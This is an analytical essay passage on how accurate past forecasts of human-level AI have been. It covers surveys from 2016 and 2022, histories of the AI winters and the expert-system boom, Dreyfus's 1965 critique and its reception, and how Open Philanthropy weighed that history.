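Even with a perfect collection of old forecasts, it would be difficult to say how accurate they were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the track record of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, in all fields, but learned little. Many forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. Others were precise, but nobody had kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or wildly overconfident. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so it was hard to tell skilful forecasts from easy ones.

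One of his examples of vagueness is the RAND sentence about "high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. It would, because in the original forecast Gordon and Helmer's panel had considered exactly such a machine, with a minimum score, but the sentence leaves this out. Some forecasts may look impossible to score only because a summary omitted their details.

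The early predictions of HLMI are harder to evaluate. Good gave ranges of dates and, in 1965, a rough probability, but most of the others gave a date without a probability. We can therefore say that they were wrong, but not how surprised the forecasters should have been.

### The record since 2016

More recent surveys avoid some of these problems. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay, and how likely each was by various dates. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the answers with what AI had achieved by February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 milestones by then and judged that 10 had been reached.

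Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, or two-thirds as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. This is good evidence that they had the overall pace about right, but weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Giving all 32 milestones a 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.21.

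In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the date of each milestone with the median prediction and reached a similar conclusion. Six predictions were too early and six too late. But when Grace's team repeated the survey in summer 2022, the new respondents did much worse. Nine milestones arrived sooner than predicted and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence intervals. ChatGPT reached five of the nine within about three months of the survey, although the median predictions for them were four to ten years. AI could already do others, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series, when the researchers answered.

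Alexander's finding that no milestone arrived later than predicted is weaker evidence than it sounds. He scored the survey in 2023, and its earliest median date was 2024, so the scoring could reveal only forecasts that were too cautious, which is the reverse of the problem with failed predictions. The size of the misses is better evidence, and so is the progress on a milestone that looked remote at the time, proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Its median date was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey, but AI systems were proving such theorems by 2026.

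Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between staying the same and staying the same number of years away. Wording also has a large effect. In 2016 the median forecast for machines that could do everything better and more cheaply than people was 45 years when the question asked about tasks, but 122 years when it asked about occupations. If specialists' answers can differ that much between two versions of nearly the same question, Michie's results may also have depended heavily on his wording.

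*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest that Open Philanthropy had commissioned on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found no overall bias among the forecasters, who had money at stake. They had, however, underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Benchmarks are the closest of these to a measure of capability. Most of the questions covered a few years at most, though, and success over such short periods may not carry over to forecasts of HLMI.

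## What the histories and the early doubters show

For the decades after Michie's 1972 survey, Muehlhauser relied mostly on histories of the field. These histories disagree about when money and enthusiasm ran short, but Muehlhauser found that they all describe researchers who had realised by the early to mid 1970s, if not sooner, how difficult HLMI would be.

Daniel Crevier writes that older researchers gradually realized in the 1970s that they had expected progress much too soon, and that some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming when AI revived in the 1980s. Nils Nilsson wrote in 1995 that the field had turned during the 1970s from general problem solvers to programs that were expert at one thing, partly because building general intelligence was "very hard". The change came later in some places. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and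 found it growing so fast that general intelligence seemed as if it might be close. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, researchers had found that their methods didn't work on larger problems.

The MIRI dataset supports the same conclusion. It has only three dated predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the brain and projected when computers would match it. But the dataset leaves out McCarthy's cautious "five to 500 years" of 1977, and a thorough search of the period might also find bold forecasts.

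### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Many accounts describe the mid-1970s as the first "AI winter", when funding and confidence collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that led the British government to end support for AI at all but two universities. In the United States, the defence research agency ARPA, which had paid for much of the early work, cut its spending on AI around the same time.

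Thomas Haigh argues in his Communications of the ACM column that no such winter happened. The AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst, the group had 3,500 members, or one in eleven ACM members. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, but he thinks their troubles dominate accounts of the period because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

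Membership figures don't record what researchers expected, and a field can grow while its members become more modest about what they will achieve. Haigh's argument therefore doesn't undermine Muehlhauser's finding about forecasts, and Haigh agrees that the founders greatly overestimated their methods. The figures do weaken the idea that the whole field went quiet about HLMI because it had run out of money. Crevier's explanation, that researchers had learned from their mistakes, fits a growing field better. The two explanations are harder to separate for Minsky and McCarthy, whose laboratories depended heavily on ARPA.

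### The expert-system boom

To build an expert system, engineers interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. The best-known example, XCON, started with 480 rules and configured customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. Haigh's sequel, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), reports that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

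Muehlhauser thinks this excitement was mainly about useful narrow programs. He did find a 1982 *Fortune* article that began by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. It quoted the MIT researcher Patrick Winston, who worried that "romantic expectations" would again end in disappointment.

Other senior researchers were worried too. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion from the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing "deep unease" among people who had been in AI for more than about four years. In his worst case, the military's self-driving vehicles would fail, start-ups would collapse and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial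 intelligence". He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Much of what he described came true. The military abandoned its vehicle project at the end of 1987, and companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work.

The boom also included Cyc, which Haigh describes as a project to give a computer everyday knowledge rather than a narrow skill. Doug Lenat, who began it in the early 1980s, estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of this knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn everything else from books and newspapers. His prediction comes close to a forecast of general AI, and a large industrial consortium paid for the work.

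Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, sees the same pattern in both periods, with researchers raising money on claims they can't fulfil. He quotes Moravec's recollection that researchers had promised ARPA too much and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". In the 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, used a threat to the same effect, touring American computer science departments at his own expense to warn that Japan's new "Fifth Generation" computing project would make that country the dominant industrial power. Within months of his 1983 book on the subject, the United States had two large programmes of its own.

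Garvey's account adds a motive for overpromising, the need for money, that is easy to miss in Muehlhauser's collection of published predictions because researchers made many of their promises in grant proposals. It also gives a second case of AI researchers promising too much, in the 1980s, but they mostly promised commercial and military usefulness within a few years. The decade is therefore good evidence for discounting what researchers say when they need money, but much weaker evidence that they habitually expect HLMI too soon.

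### Dreyfus's critique of 1965

Muehlhauser expected the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early attack on AI to be poor, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He had no time to explain why. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, begins by comparing what researchers had promised with what they had done. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, said in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

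Dreyfus saw the same pattern in every branch of AI, an early success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns. He compared researchers who called this progress to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be on his way to the moon. His explanation was that people solve these problems with abilities that the programs lacked:

- **Using cues at the edge of awareness.** A chess player notices an undefended rook without examining each piece in turn, and only then starts working through possible moves. A program has to search from the beginning, and the number of positions soon becomes unmanageable.
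- **Seeing what is essential.** Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its solutions to logic problems. But before it could plan anything, they had to sort its twelve operations into eight that mattered and four that didn't.
- **Tolerating ambiguity.** "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where it might mean a mile away. People make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires.

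He then argued that faster machines and cleverer rules of thumb would not be enough, because a digital computer needs its information in separate, unambiguous pieces. In a horse race, the deciding factor might be that a horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss the fact that mattered. Dreyfus used this reasoning to sort intelligent activities by whether computers could manage them:

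| Activity | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal tasks | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading typed pages | Programmable, with more progress likely |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, go, difficult theorems | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Everyday, non-formal tasks | Understanding language, recognising distorted patterns | Beyond digital computers |

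Dreyfus was right about the programs of his time, which did not lead to general intelligence. Researchers worked for decades on the difficulties he identified, such as the amount of background knowledge needed to understand a sentence. In 1966, the year after his paper, a government committee also concluded that machine translation of general scientific text was not in prospect.

He was wrong about what digital computers could do. They now beat the best players at chess and go, prove difficult theorems and translate well. He borrowed one of his main examples from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation, who had claimed that no imaginable program could tell that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen". Today's language models do this easily.

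In Dreyfus's defence, Muehlhauser says that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including the brain. But he dismissed this as impossible in practice, advised researchers to look to non-digital machines in the long run, and concluded that "the boundary is near". This goes much further than saying that the methods of the time had stalled. He overlooked the possibility that an ordinary computer could run a very different kind of program, such as a neural network. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, so nobody has to write down every relevant fact or rule.

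Seymour Papert of MIT identified this weakness in his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could work. The charge is fair for the predictions about language and chess, but it doesn't apply to Dreyfus's list of missed deadlines.

### Taube, Shannon and Pierce

The librarian Mortimer Taube had published a book-length critique in 1961. He relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser objects that if human brains can be intelligent despite the theorem, Taube gives no reason why machines can't. He stopped reading after four chapters and doubts the book would have persuaded him at the time.

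Claude Shannon's doubts were more specific. In 1961 he said that computers were poor at recognising patterns and exercising judgement. He said that doing these things efficiently might require a new type of machine, in which many components shared each function, and that designing one could be very difficult. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

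Dreyfus cited Shannon as the one person who understood that digital computers could not cope with ambiguity, but Shannon had said only that a different machine "may" be necessary. He also thought suitable hardware would probably be available if someone solved the design problem within a few years, and he expected remarkable advances from existing methods over the next ten or twenty. A colleague who ranked scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled minds had placed him slightly on the believers' side. Shannon never gave a date for HLMI, but Muehlhauser reasonably infers that he thought it implausible within a few decades.

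Shannon made his 1961 remarks in a lecture series at MIT, which Greenberger published as *Computers and the world of the future* (1962). He was discussing a talk by John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of the field was "almost completely false" because it took no account of progress. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then offered some bets, including that a properly programmed computer of the day could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it.

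The exchange shows that an intelligent outsider could listen to two of the leading optimists and remain unconvinced, but not how typical Pierce was. He was an eminent engineer, experienced at judging technical claims, and he later chaired the committee that reported on machine translation in 1966.

### Fifteen hours or forty

Muehlhauser used these doubters to judge what he would have believed at the time. He might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky. If he had studied for more than 40 hours and had the job of advising a large funder, his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce, especially after Dreyfus's paper appeared at the end of 1965.

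The hindsight Muehlhauser admits to affected what he chose to read as well as how he reacted to it, because by 2016 he knew which critics were worth finding. Even then, he expected little from Dreyfus, a philosopher who had written a dissertation on Heidegger. In 1965 he might have ignored Dreyfus or assumed that the experts had an answer. He would also have had less reason to distrust experts, since most of the research on how badly they forecast came later.

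Evidence that required no hindsight gives better support for the 40-hour judgement. By 1965 several short-range predictions had failed, and anyone could have checked them. Some of the most useful pessimists were specialists writing about their own subjects. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical translation dictionary, called the outlook for high-quality machine translation "grim" in 1963. Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the problems in organising his programs remained unsolved to some extent. Dreyfus quotes both. Even in a business magazine, *Fortune*, Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) described the "colossal job that remains to be done".

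A diligent investigator could therefore have known that progress was slower than the optimists claimed, but it would have been harder to know how much slower. Someone who accepted Dreyfus's whole argument would have avoided Simon's mistake, but would also have expected digital computers never to understand language.

### How Open Philanthropy used the review

Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10% for transformative AI within 20 years depended partly on how far to trust AI researchers. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Besides comparing transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, Karnofsky (2016) gave three more concrete tests for it, any one of which would be enough:

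- AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that caused a change on that scale.
- AI could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment or most wages in 2016, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main cause of such a change.

This is mostly a less demanding standard than HLMI, because AI could transform the world while remaining worse than people at many jobs.

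From Muehlhauser's review, Karnofsky concluded that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one earlier period, and that there was a substantial chance his own team would have believed them. Muehlhauser was more hopeful, and thought a funder's analyst would probably have sided with the doubters after 40 hours of work. Karnofsky saw little evidence of excessive optimism after the mid-1970s. He still discounted researchers' views somewhat, because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, but he thought the history gave little reason to discount them further.

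The most serious objection is still that the only earlier wave of such forecasts was wrong. The years after it, when researchers made few such forecasts, don't count in their favour.

One failure is weak evidence, though, and its effect depends on what else someone knows. Suppose you think a wave of optimism has a 10% chance of being right, and you are as confident in that estimate as if you had seen ten waves and one had come true. Another failure lowers the estimate to one in eleven, or 9%, and counting the 1980s as well lowers it to 8%. If you give your initial estimate only the weight of a single observation, the same two failures lower it to 5% and then to about 3%. One failure also does little to discredit a 10% estimate. Someone who said in 1965 that HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 1985 would have made a sensible forecast, even though it didn't arrive.

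The objection is strongest if Karnofsky had little independent evidence, and much of his evidence came from AI researchers. He relied most on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career researchers who were also his close friends, and he acknowledged the risk in this.

But the checks that would have exposed the optimists in 1965 produced different results in 2016. Programs were improving faster than many researchers had expected. In a standard test of image recognition, for example, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Karnofsky also looked for a systematic argument that advanced AI was centuries away, as the prominent researcher Andrew Ng had suggested it might be, and could not find one. These findings are a better reason to take the 10% estimate seriously than the shortage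 of false alarms since 1973, though they don't establish that 10% was the right number.
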